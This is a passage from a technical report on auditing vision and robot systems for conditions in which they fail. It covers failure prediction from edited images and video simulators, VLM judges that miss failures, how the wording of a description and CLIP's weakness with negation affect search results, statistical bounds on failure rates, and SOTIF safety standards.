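anomaly rate α_f = (edited images with s(o) > τ) / (all edited images)

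predicted success rate = 1 − α_f

The threshold τ comes from the scores of n ordinary images that the policy did not see in training. If the policy succeeds in a share R of ordinary attempts, τ is the ⌈(n + 1)R⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With R = 0.65 and n = 100, τ is the 66th smallest score, which leaves 34 ordinary images above it, about as many as the 35 failures expected in 100 attempts. If 90 of 100 images edited to show blue light score above τ, the predicted success rate under blue light is 10%.

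The threshold makes the number of anomalies match the number of failures, but the images flagged as anomalies may not be the ones on which the robot fails. RoboART relies on failures becoming more common as images become less familiar.

The researchers checked this with more than 500 trials on a real robot arm that picks up objects. They tested two policies, both of which take a point that an operator selects on the object instead of a language command. The twelve conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table, four extra objects, a person close to the table, and a changed table height.

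The average difference between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The researchers describe these errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials per condition, but the second policy's figure probably includes real mistakes by RoboART. A success rate measured over 20 trials can be off by 0.2 in a single condition, but averaged over twelve conditions, that noise would produce an error of only about 0.09.

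Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The effect of height would have been hard to guess, because the training data contained objects in many positions on the table, which might have prepared the policy for a new height. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter far more than the person.

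However, the written instruction changed only the colour of the mat on the table, and the researchers then zoomed in on the table to imitate a different height. The predicted drop may therefore partly reflect the new colour.

The researchers also collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions that RoboART predicted to be worst. Further training on this data made the first policy two to seven times as successful in those conditions, and two to five times as successful with lights and tables of other colours. They did not compare this with an hour of data from randomly chosen conditions. Since the training also helped in conditions it did not cover, data from randomly chosen conditions might have worked well too.

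### What the first image cannot show

An edited photograph shows the scene before the robot moves. If a bottle is heavier than it looks or a cup is slippery, the photograph doesn't change, so neither does RoboART's prediction. The photograph also cannot show whether the arm will knock over a candle on its way to the object, or whether the policy will try again after a failed grasp. The first image could be equally familiar to two policies, yet only one might recover when the object slips.

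The edits also have visual flaws. Changing the colour of the light leaves the shadows where they were, and RoboART edits the overhead and wrist cameras' images separately, so a new object may have a different shape in each. These flaws may matter less than the method's basic assumption. Using real first images of the twelve conditions instead of edited ones gave errors of 0.20 and 0.21, no better than before, but the researchers had only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones.

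A physics simulator can test contact directly. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search that makes small changes to an object's shape until the robot fails to grasp or insert it. A VLM chooses which parts to deform, and in grasping tests its choices led to severe failures in fewer steps than people's choices did. The researchers confirmed some of the failures on real robots. The tested policies work from the shapes and positions of objects and take no commands.

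### Letting the policy act in a generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that tests robot policies in generated video. An image editor changes a photograph from the overhead camera to fit a written description, and a version of the video model Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras. The policy chooses its movements based on these images, the video model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy responds to the new images. After eight seconds, a person judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

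The tested policies take written commands. In some tests, the researchers changed the background or added a soft toy but kept the command the same. In others, they told the robot to move an unfamiliar object. Many of the failures in these tests happened because the robot misunderstood the command, as when it reached for a banana instead of a pink brush.

The researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran over 1,600 trials in total. For their best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. That figure is based on only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

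Later papers on other simulators report closer agreement with real evaluations when comparing policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six general-purpose policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, with GPT-5 judging the videos. But the simulator in the second paper received each policy's actions in advance, so the policy did not respond to the generated video. This avoids one source of error, because flaws in the video could not change the policy's movements.

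General-purpose policies like these usually take commands in words. The commands must still make sense after an edit, and the task must still be possible. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) therefore instructs the image editor to keep the task achievable when adding distracting objects.

A simulator's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real ones and still be wrong. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and a simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is 1, but every difference between policies is half its real size. An auditor who wants to know how much blue light harms a policy needs the size of the difference to be right. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a simulator should preserve a policy's ranking, success and risks, yet it uses a correlation as its central measure.

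Veo's predicted success rates were too low, but *BridgeV2W* (2026) reports a simulator that predicted rates that were too high. The simulator was trained mostly on videos of experts succeeding, so it generated successful grasps even when the grasp was slightly off. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same problem in earlier video models and reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real trials. The four policies in that test take language commands.

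*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its simulator underestimated success for familiar actions and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. This is particularly bad for an audit because unfamiliar actions are probably more common in unusual conditions. Suppose a policy actually succeeds 80% of the time in ordinary light and 40% in blue light, but the simulator predicts 70% and 55%. Blue light still ranks as the harder condition, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 15.

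Simulated contact is again a weak point. In one of Veo's videos, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another. According to *PlayWorld* (2026), small errors in tasks with a lot of contact can quickly compound, producing false events and inconsistent policy rankings. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that behaves differently.

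An auditor can also describe the bad outcome. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards an event described in words, while trying to keep the video plausible. This finds the event more efficiently than generating many videos and picking the best match. The robot part of the test used 100 attempts that had really failed, so it could not show how often steering would produce a video of failure when the real attempt succeeded. A steered video is a good reason to run a real trial, but it does not show how likely the failure is.

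### RoboMD: searching between recorded attempts

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, search a space of vectors instead of generating images. They first run the policy under known variations, such as a red table or green light, and record which attempts fail. They then train a network that combines the robot's images with a short text and places attempts with the same outcome close together. For two attempts at distance d, training tries to reduce

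- d, if both succeeded or both failed
- max(0, m − d), if only one succeeded

where m is a chosen margin. With m = 1, two failures at a distance of 0.6 contribute 0.6, so training pulls them together. A failure and a success at a distance of 0.3 contribute 0.7, so training pushes them apart.

A second program then learns to move through this space towards failures. It earns a reward when the nearest recorded attempt is a failure, and the reward shrinks as the program moves further from the recorded attempts or repeats itself. This search needs no further robot trials, but its predictions are only as reliable as the recorded attempts they extend. Some points in the space also don't correspond to any possible scene.

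On 21 variations absent from training, accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task and policy. In a separate test with pairs of one success and one failure, RoboMD ranked the failure as riskier 81% of the time. GPT-4o, given five examples, did so 54% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

RoboMD had an advantage because it had trained on the tested policy's successes and failures. Still, the result contrasts with the earlier tests on image detectors, where a language model's general knowledge predicted many weak conditions. One reason may be that robot policies have less in common with each other than image detectors do. Sagar and colleagues found that policies with different designs failed under quite different variations. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o.

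Further training on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest improved a cube-lifting policy from 68% to 93%, while training on all known failures improved it to 85%. The selected failures took up 1.3 gigabytes, and the full set took up 9 gigabytes. Most of the policies that Sagar and colleagues tested do not take language as input, but four (ModAttn, SmolVLA, π0 and GR00T) do.

### From recorded failures to descriptions

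If a robot has already failed many times, software can start with the recordings and find words for them. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, do this in four steps:

1. Starting at the moment of failure, a program moves backwards and forwards through the video and keeps a frame whenever its CLIP vector differs enough from that of the last frame kept.
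2. A VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, explains the failure from these frames.
3. A language model sorts all the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list.
4. The language model assigns each recording to the categories that fit.

The researchers compared the results with expert labels for a kitchen robot's failures. A language model judged that the VLM's explanation agreed with the expert's for 76% of 100 simulated failures and 57% of 30 real ones. The final list covered all eight of the experts' categories. The last step, assigning explanations to categories, had an F1 score of 85.5%.

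The list of categories can therefore be complete even if many of the explanations are wrong. If the robot drops a pot and the VLM describes the failure as choosing the wrong pot, the recording may be counted as a planning error. Dropping and planning errors both belong on the list, but the counts would understate how often the robot drops things, and engineers might fix the wrong part.

The best practical evidence comes from a wheeled robot that crosses simulated offices. Its policy takes camera images, speeds and a goal position as input, but no language. The failure categories included thin protruding objects, blank walls and narrow gaps. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 new training samples in places with these features, which reduced the failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%. This comparison is stronger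 evidence for the categories than agreement with a language model, because the targeted data led to fewer collisions.

The method also sorted 1,500 dash-cam videos of crashes and near misses into categories such as rear-end collisions. This shows that it can organise driving failures, but it does not test an automated driving system, because humans were driving.

As with the snow query in VISLIX, an auditor cannot tell from recordings of failures alone how often a condition leads to failure. To determine whether blank walls are an error slice, the auditor also needs to know how often the robot passed them safely.

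### How often VLMs miss a failure

Gupta and colleagues gave the VLM only failed attempts. In most audits, someone must first decide which attempts failed, and researchers increasingly use a VLM for this. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts, about half of them failures, from 14 sources. Each judge received a recording of the attempt and a text description of the robot's task.

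The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, told successes from failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no judge scored above 0.60. The five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest, and each scored below the model it was built from, some only slightly.

The judges usually detected when a robot moved the wrong object. They were less reliable when the gripper closed on nothing or a peg stopped just short of its hole, since the difference may be visible in only a few pixels. The researchers read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the second-best judge, and found that it tended to treat unclear evidence as success. In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's output described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

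FailBench includes the 30 real kitchen failures that Gupta and colleagues used. Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 12 of them as failures in one run and 17 in another with different settings. The robots followed a script that fixed the outcome in advance, so the failures may not be typical of a learned policy. But the test shows that recognising a failure can be harder than explaining one already pointed out.

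The effect on an audit is easy to calculate. Let p be the real failure rate, a the share of failures that the judge recognises, and b the share of successes that it recognises. Then

reported failure rate = a · p + (1 − b) · (1 − p)

If a and b are the same in two conditions, the reported difference equals the real difference multiplied by a + b − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The best judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which gives a factor of 0.54, so the reported difference would be only about half the real one. The best judge on assembly tasks scores 0.60, which gives a factor of 0.20, so the reported difference would be only a fifth of the real one.

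Suppose a judge recognises 60% of failures and 94% of successes in ordinary light. The table shows what it would report if dim light made the robot fail more often:

| Condition | Real failure rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 10% | 11% |
| Dim light, judge as reliable as before | 50% | 33% |
| Dim light, judge recognises only 40% of failures | 50% | 23% |

In the last row, dim light affects both the robot and the judge, and a gap of 40 points shrinks to 12. An auditor with a threshold of 20 points would wrongly conclude that dim light is not a problem.

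This also explains how a video simulator with a VLM as judge can reach a correlation of 0.98. If the judge errs at the same rate on every policy, the differences between policies all shrink by the same factor, and neither the ranking nor the correlation changes.

If a VLM selects the recordings for Gupta and colleagues' method, any failures it misses will also be missing from the list of categories. It will tend to miss slipped grasps and incomplete insertions, so the list could omit a common type of failure even if it describes the selected failures accurately.

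Simple remedies have helped only a little. When Navasardyan and colleagues had a model crop the video to the region that shows the outcome, the best judge's balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much. Newer models may be better judges, and an auditor can check this by having people label a random sample that includes attempts the judge called successful.

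### Explanations from inside the policy

A video may show that a gripper closed before it reached a bowl, but not whether the error was in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in its timing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in the policy's internal vectors. All the policies it tests take language commands.

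The MIND method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of the policy's internal vectors as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A program compares the features with a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". It names a feature after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is strongly active, including in new attempts. If the "gripper closing next" feature is active while the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, MIND can report that the policy selected the closing action too early.

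The researchers also forced individual features to stay active while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in the OpenVLA policy, this made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. In another policy, π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction. A feature that reliably accompanies a movement may therefore not cause that movement when it is forced to stay active.

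MIND is better at detecting failures than at explaining them. In simulation with π0.5, it had an AUC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 0.988 and 6% for a monitor that used the whole internal vector. On a real robot, MIND's main version had AUCs of only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, which could be due to chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low scores to the operators stopping failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

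The written explanations had the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and in 3 of 8 cases for the real robot's stove task. A simple rule applied to the same simulated records did about as well as the language model that wrote the explanations. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the list of concepts, which does not cover every stage of a task. As with CB-SLICE, the method cannot identify a cause that is missing from its list.

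## How the auditor's wording changes what is found

Auditors who write their own descriptions are not limited to a fixed list of concepts, but two people often describe the same failures differently. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, only about half of the descriptions they could check identified a real weakness. The wording also determines which images a matcher returns. Many matchers ignore the word "without", and even switching to a synonym can replace a third of the results.

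### Different people, same failures

Johnson and colleagues trained a small classifier on COCO photographs and looked at the airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli that it missed. They made 20 groups of images with Domino, 20 with PlaneSpot, and 20 by drawing missed images at random. PlaneSpot clusters images as Domino does, but uses the classifier's internal vectors and confidence instead of a joint embedding.

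Each of 15 participants saw 20 images from each of 12 groups, with the classifier's misses outlined in red. For each group, they described one condition in which the classifier does badly and marked the images that fitted it. This gave 180 descriptions, three for each group.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test images of that object, looked at the top 80, and kept up to 40 that fitted. They did this without knowing which images the classifier had missed. A description counted as correct if accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". For 44 descriptions, they found fewer than 15 fitting images and left them out. The results for the other 136 were:

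| Source of the images | Correct descriptions (%) | Average number of the 20 images that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Random misses | 35 | 8.8 |
| All | 51 | |

(The last column covers all 180 descriptions.) Only Domino's lead over random misses was statistically significant.

How well a description fitted the images did not predict whether it was correct. Of all the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. The correlation between fit and correctness was 0.06. With about 85 descriptions, the true correlation could be as high as 0.27, but even then fit would be a poor guide to correctness.

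The likely reason is that these methods are designed to group errors together. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. If 200 photographs show giraffes behind fences, it misses 34 of them. A method could easily put 15 of those misses in a group of 20 of these photographs. "Giraffe behind a fence" would then fit every image in the group, and the classifier would appear to miss 75% of such giraffes, when it actually misses 17% of them, the same as for other giraffes.

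All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For one group, all three wrote that the classifier does badly on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed.

Even the judgements of equivalence were uncertain. Two annotators compared the descriptions, and the researchers counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator did. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent, so requiring both to agree would have left 26. However, their instructions treated "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" as different, because some images fit only the second. Some of the differences between descriptions may therefore concern how broad the condition is rather than what causes the failure.

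The share of correct descriptions also depended on how the researchers searched. When they compared accuracy with all images of the object instead of the 100 closest to its name, only 37% of descriptions were correct. When they also ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name alone, the figure rose to 68%. In a smaller test with five descriptions, the classifier was right on only 30% of the fitting images from this ranking, compared with 47% of those from the ordinary ranking. The ordinary ranking probably favoured clear, typical pictures of the object because the object's name was in the query.

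Domino ranked first and random misses last under all three methods, so that order is more reliable than the 51% figure. The participants were all computer science students, and they studied one classifier and one dataset of familiar objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. The images used for checking came from the same test set as the groups, not from a fresh sample. The instructions also allowed only one condition per group. In a pilot study without that rule, people often combined two, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal".

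### Four wordings for one weakness

The invented stop-sign data from the start of the report can show how wording affects a result. The detector finds 93% of all signs but only 18 of the 40 that are partly covered by snow. Suppose another 160 photographs show clean signs in snowy streets, and 20 show signs partly covered by leaves or stickers. With a perfect matcher, four descriptions would give these results:

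| Description | Photographs that fit | Signs found | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop sign in a snowy street" | 200 | 170 | 85% | 8 points |
| "stop sign partly covered by snow" | 40 | 18 | 45% | 48 points |
| "stop sign partly covered by snow on a country road at dusk" | 3 | 1 | 33% | 60 points |
| "partly covered stop sign" | 60 | 27 | 45% | 48 points |

The description "stop sign in a snowy street" is too broad. It includes 160 clean signs that dilute the failure, so an auditor with a threshold of 20 points would conclude that snow isn't a problem.

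The description with the country road has the widest gap, but only three photographs match it. Two misses out of three are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. An auditor who keeps adding details to a description will often reach a dramatic percentage because so few cases remain. Many of the 44 descriptions that Johnson and colleagues could not check may also have been too narrow.

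An auditor who describes a sign detector's failures as "partly covered by snow" has found a real error slice but misidentified the cause. The detector does just as badly when leaves or stickers cover the sign, so the problem is the covering. A company that collected snowy photographs might fix the failure in winter and still have it in summer. The auditor can discover this only by trying a description that doesn't mention snow.

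The detector also misses signs faded by the sun, but an auditor using these four descriptions would not find this failure because none of them mentions fading. Clinical reports similarly leave out features that radiologists have no reason to mention.

Ordinary words also have default meanings that an auditor may not notice. In Japan, a stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards. An English search for "stop sign partly covered by snow" will probably return mostly octagons, because English captions on the web mostly describe those. Someone auditing a car for Hokkaido should describe the triangle, or search in Japanese with a matcher that supports it. Rare words probably cause similar trouble. A matcher was trained on fewer examples of "rime" than of "frost", so it is worth trying both.

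### When the matcher ignores "without"

An auditor often needs cases that lack something, such as a collapsed lung without a chest tube or, for comparison, a stop sign without snow. Joint embeddings are particularly bad at finding such cases.

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had CLIP choose the best of four captions for each photograph. On one collection, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when the correct caption said that something was absent. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP did worse because it tended to choose captions that mentioned a visible object, even if they said the object was absent. Larger versions did no better. On chest X-rays, negation reduced the accuracy of two medical models that match images to text by 15.8% and 33.2%.

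There is a geometric reason for this. In the earlier two-dimensional space, where the axes track stop signs and snow, let a clean sign be at (4, 0) and a covered sign at (4, 3). If the description is at (1, w), its dot products with the two photographs are

- clean sign: 4×1 + 0×w = 4
- covered sign: 4×1 + 3×w = 4 + 3w

A search for "stop sign without snow" ranks the clean sign first only if w, the description's value on the snow axis, is negative. Training pulls this description towards photographs with no snow, which have a value of 0 on that axis. w therefore doesn't affect their dot products with the description, so this part of training never pushes w below zero. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Know-Thy-Not* for an idealised space in which no picture has a negative value on any axis.

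Real vectors have a fixed length, so ignoring snow by setting w = 0 already helps a little. The cosine similarity is then 1 for the clean sign and 0.8 for the covered one. Kim and colleagues tested this on searches in which every picture showed the wanted object and some also showed the unwanted one. A score of 100 meant that all the correct pictures came first. SigLIP2 So400m, a newer and larger matcher, scored 61.5, slightly below an older, smaller CLIP model. Removing the unwanted object's direction from the description raised SigLIP2's score to 78.6.

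Subtracting a separate penalty for each picture that seemed to contain the unwanted object raised it further, to 87.1. This required no retraining. An auditor can do something similar by hand by searching for "stop sign", scoring the results for "snow on the sign", and removing those with high scores.

Negation does less harm when the unwanted object is rare. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a VLM judge the first picture that CLIP returned for each negated query. The picture matched the rest of the query 47.2% of the time, and matched the whole query, including the negation, 40.3% of the time. So about six in seven of the pictures that matched the rest of the query also lacked the unwanted object, probably because most objects are absent from most pictures. Chest tubes are a harder case for an auditor, because they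 appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined.

The same study found that the usual benchmark underrates matchers because it counts a single picture as correct for each query. By that measure, CLIP's first result was right only 24% of the time.

Vision-language models handle negation better than joint embeddings in some tests but still make mistakes. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *NegVQA* that 20 of these models did substantially worse on negated questions than on the originals. As models grew, their performance first fell and then improved. A model's answer should normally change when the question is negated, and *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports how often it does. On one set of visual questions, the rate rose from 46.3% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 77.5% for the largest, and was 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna.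 It is therefore safer to ask a model "Is there snow on the sign?" and keep the pictures for which it answers "no" than to ask whether the sign is free of snow.

### Word order, relations and numbers

"Snow on a stop sign" and "a stop sign on snow" use nearly the same words for different scenes. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP and related models on pairs of captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". CLIP chose the correct caption 59.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Several related models scored below 50%. Training CLIP on paraphrases raised its score only to 60.7%.

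Matchers are better at recognising which objects are present than at recognising their colour or number. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) changed one word in captions of COCO photographs and checked whether CLIP still scored the original caption higher. It did so 95% of the time when the object changed, 83% when the colour changed, and 66% when the number changed. A search for "two stop signs" may therefore return many pictures with only one.

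Newer training methods have reduced some of these faults. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) describes a version of CLIP that improved by 21.9% on a test of word order and 14.4% on relations. It improved by only 5.8% on attributes, where the matcher must connect a property such as colour with the right object.

*MLLMCLIP* (2026) reports that vision-language models (VLMs) do well on multiple-choice questions about such captions, but that versions retrained to produce embeddings do substantially worse. This suggests using an embedding to quickly find a few thousand pictures that contain snow and stop signs, then asking a VLM whether the snow is on the sign in each one. The shortlist should be long enough to leave out few relevant pictures.

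### When every result confirms the suspicion

AdaVision steers its search toward images similar to earlier failures. This inflates failure rates and can also make an auditor too confident in a description such as "stop sign partly covered by snow", because each new miss seems to support it.

To measure how strongly AdaVision steers in this way, Gao and colleagues compared it with plain text search on 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a stop sign on the road", and labelled 100 results per topic from each method. Once AdaVision had a few failures to work from, it found further failures much faster than plain search did.

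Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools for checking a suspicion retrieve the cases most similar to those that already support it. They suggest retrieving cases that contradict it instead, but did not test whether this leads to more accurate descriptions. VLSlice already shows users counterexamples, but its study also did not measure how often users' conclusions were correct.

For the snow description, the auditor should look at the signs without snow that the detector misses, as well as the snow-covered signs it finds. The detector misses 48 signs without snow, and 11 of these are covered by leaves or stickers. Looking through all 48 would show the auditor that "covered by snow" is too narrow, which photographs of snowy signs could not show.

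### Comparing paraphrases

A simple way to find out how much a result depends on its wording is to run the search again with paraphrases and compare the lists. Cheng, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Dual-encoder Vision-language Models for Paraphrased Retrieval*, use a measure called Jaccard similarity:

overlap = images in both lists / images in at least one list

If two lists of 100 images share 40, there are 100 + 100 − 40 = 160 different images, so the overlap is 40/160, or 25%.

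Paraphrasing a query normally changes some of the results. Kim, Yoon and colleagues report that CLIP's top ten results for two paraphrases overlap by 57.7% on average, which corresponds to about seven shared images. Their best retrained model reached 66.2%. In one of their examples, replacing "kid" with "child" in a query about a box of pizza had a larger effect than average, leaving only one image in common among CLIP's top results.

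Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, compared longer lists, using descriptions of people such as "a photo of a young female academic". The last column converts their averages into approximate overlaps:

| Change to the description | Images shared by the two top-100 lists | Approximate overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89 | 80% |
| A language model rewords the whole description | 64 | 47% |
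| Synonyms replace both of the person's attributes | 63 | 46% |

For descriptions of women and men, the number of shared images differed by at most about four. An overlap of 25% would therefore be low for CLIP, at least on this kind of picture. Newer matchers can also be sensitive to wording. In *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), rewording a question changed Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B's vectors more than altering the image did.

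Before looking at any results, the auditor should write about five paraphrases and a rule for which images count. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. Without such a rule, the auditor may accept different images for each paraphrase. The paraphrases must also mean the same thing, so AutoMine's developers had to forbid swaps such as "stopped" for "parked".

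The failure rates matter more than the overlap. Suppose two wordings each return 100 fitting photographs and share 40. The detector misses 30 signs in list A and 12 in list B:

| Photographs | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both lists | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Only in list A | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Only in list B | 60 | 2 | 3% |

The auditor should look at the two lists of 60. Perhaps the signs in list A have snow across the letters, while those in list B have only a little along the top. In that case, the original description was too vague, and the auditor can write two more specific ones.

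Two good wordings can produce lists that overlap very little. If 1,000 photographs fit the description equally well and each wording retrieves 100 of them at random, the two lists will share only about ten of roughly 190 different photographs, an overlap of about 5%. Both lists could still give nearly the same failure rate, which would be good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the exact words.

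Paraphrases of a query can return mostly the same images even when those images don't fit the description, because every paraphrase goes through the same matcher. For example, "stop sign without snow" and "stop sign with no snow on it" may return almost identical lists of snow-covered signs. Running the paraphrases through a second matcher with a different design is a better test, but someone still has to look at a sample of the pictures.

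## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose an auditor searches for "stop sign partly covered by snow" in several wordings, looks through the pictures, and sees that the detector found every sign. If the auditor picked the pictures at random, this rules out a high failure rate among the signs that the search could reach. The auditor still learns nothing about signs that the matcher missed or conditions that nobody described.

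A clean result has at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|
| The system works in this condition | Failures stay rare in a larger random sample |
| The matcher missed the hard cases | People label a sample of the rejected cases |
| The data contain hardly any such cases | People count the cases that truly fit |
| The sample was too small | The auditor calculates an upper bound on the failure rate |
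| Nobody thought of the condition that matters | Random cases or later incidents reveal new kinds of failure |

### What 50 clean cases rule out

If the system fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, u, is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 50 cases finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, u, is 5.8%. A detector that misses 5.8% of covered signs would pass such a test one time in 20, so an auditor who tests 100 conditions with that failure rate, using 50 cases for each, will find no failures in about five of them. With 10 cases, the bound is 26%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases.

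The bound is higher if some of the cases don't count. If only 25 of the 50 photographs show covered signs, it is 11.3%. Fifty video frames from five drives past five signs may provide little more evidence than five separate cases, because the detector will often find a given sign in every frame or miss it in every frame. With five cases and no failures, the bound is 45%.

The matcher's recall, r, usually matters more than the number of cases. In the worst case, the system fails on every case that the matcher can't reach, so

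bound for the whole slice = r · u + (1 − r)

With a recall of 60% and 50 clean cases, this is 0.6 × 0.058 + 0.4, or about 43%. Testing thousands more of the reachable signs would lower it only to 40%. Raising the recall to 95% with the same 50 cases would lower it to 10.5%.

The worst case is unlikely, since a detector that finds every sign the search can reach will probably find some of the others. But if the matcher and the detector fail on the same cases, the signs the search can't reach may be much harder for the detector to find, and Gannamaneni and colleagues' simple noise correction can't reveal this.

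These bounds also require a random sample. The top of a ranked list isn't random, because clear, typical pictures tend to rank higher. Suppose 1,000 photographs show covered signs, and the detector misses 1% of the 200 that rank highest and 40% of the other 800. The top 50 will contain no misses 61% of the time, although the detector misses 32% of the signs overall. A random 50 would contain about 16 misses. The auditor should therefore choose a similarity cut-off and sample at random from everything above it.

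### The limits of a list

An auditor could try to test every combination of conditions instead of relying on hunches. With ten dimensions, such as weather and road type, and five values for each, there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of conditions and 120 × 125 = 15,000 triples.

Most of the triples would have too few cases to test. Suppose the five values in each dimension cover 80%, 10%, 5%, 4% and 1% of 10,000 photographs, and the dimensions are unrelated. The auditor should expect fewer than 50 photographs for about 13,000 of the triples, and less than one for nearly 5,000 of those. A report of no weak triples would then mostly mean that the triples had not been tested.

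Zhang and colleagues handle this better in one example, where they call the result inconclusive because GH-ESD had too few samples of "cars occluded severely by trees" to check whether errors followed a trend.

For a vehicle, the auditor can take the dimensions from the operational design domain, a list of conditions that engineers wrote before anyone saw the results. This makes gaps in the testing easy to spot. If the domain includes snow at night and the data contain only three such photographs, the auditor can report that.

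But a list of conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs, and a value such as "snow" covers everything from a few flakes to a buried sign. The list also omits whatever its writers didn't think of. In a *hazard and operability study*, engineers look for such omissions by applying guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each item. For example, applying "no" to pedestrians at night could reveal that a dataset contains none. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the method takes a lot of work and relies on expert judgement, so it makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

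### What safety standards require for unknown hazards

The safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with vehicles that perceive or decide badly even though no part is broken. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises its requirements. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios. For unknown ones, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". Their tests as a whole must also cover a representative range of the possible scenarios.

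A search with words is mainly useful for turning unknown hazards into known ones, which happens each time a description uncovers a failure. A thousand descriptions that uncover no failure are not statistical evidence about unknown hazards, because someone had to think of each description.

The standard leaves developers a lot of freedom. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Putze remarks in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) that the binding part contains few requirements compared with other standards.

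Meeting the goal before release may also cost too much if hazards come from a very large number of rare events, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out. Suppose 10,000 different events each occur once in 100 million kilometres. A car would meet one of them every 10,000 kilometres on average, and finding and fixing 100 of them would reduce the risk by only 1%.

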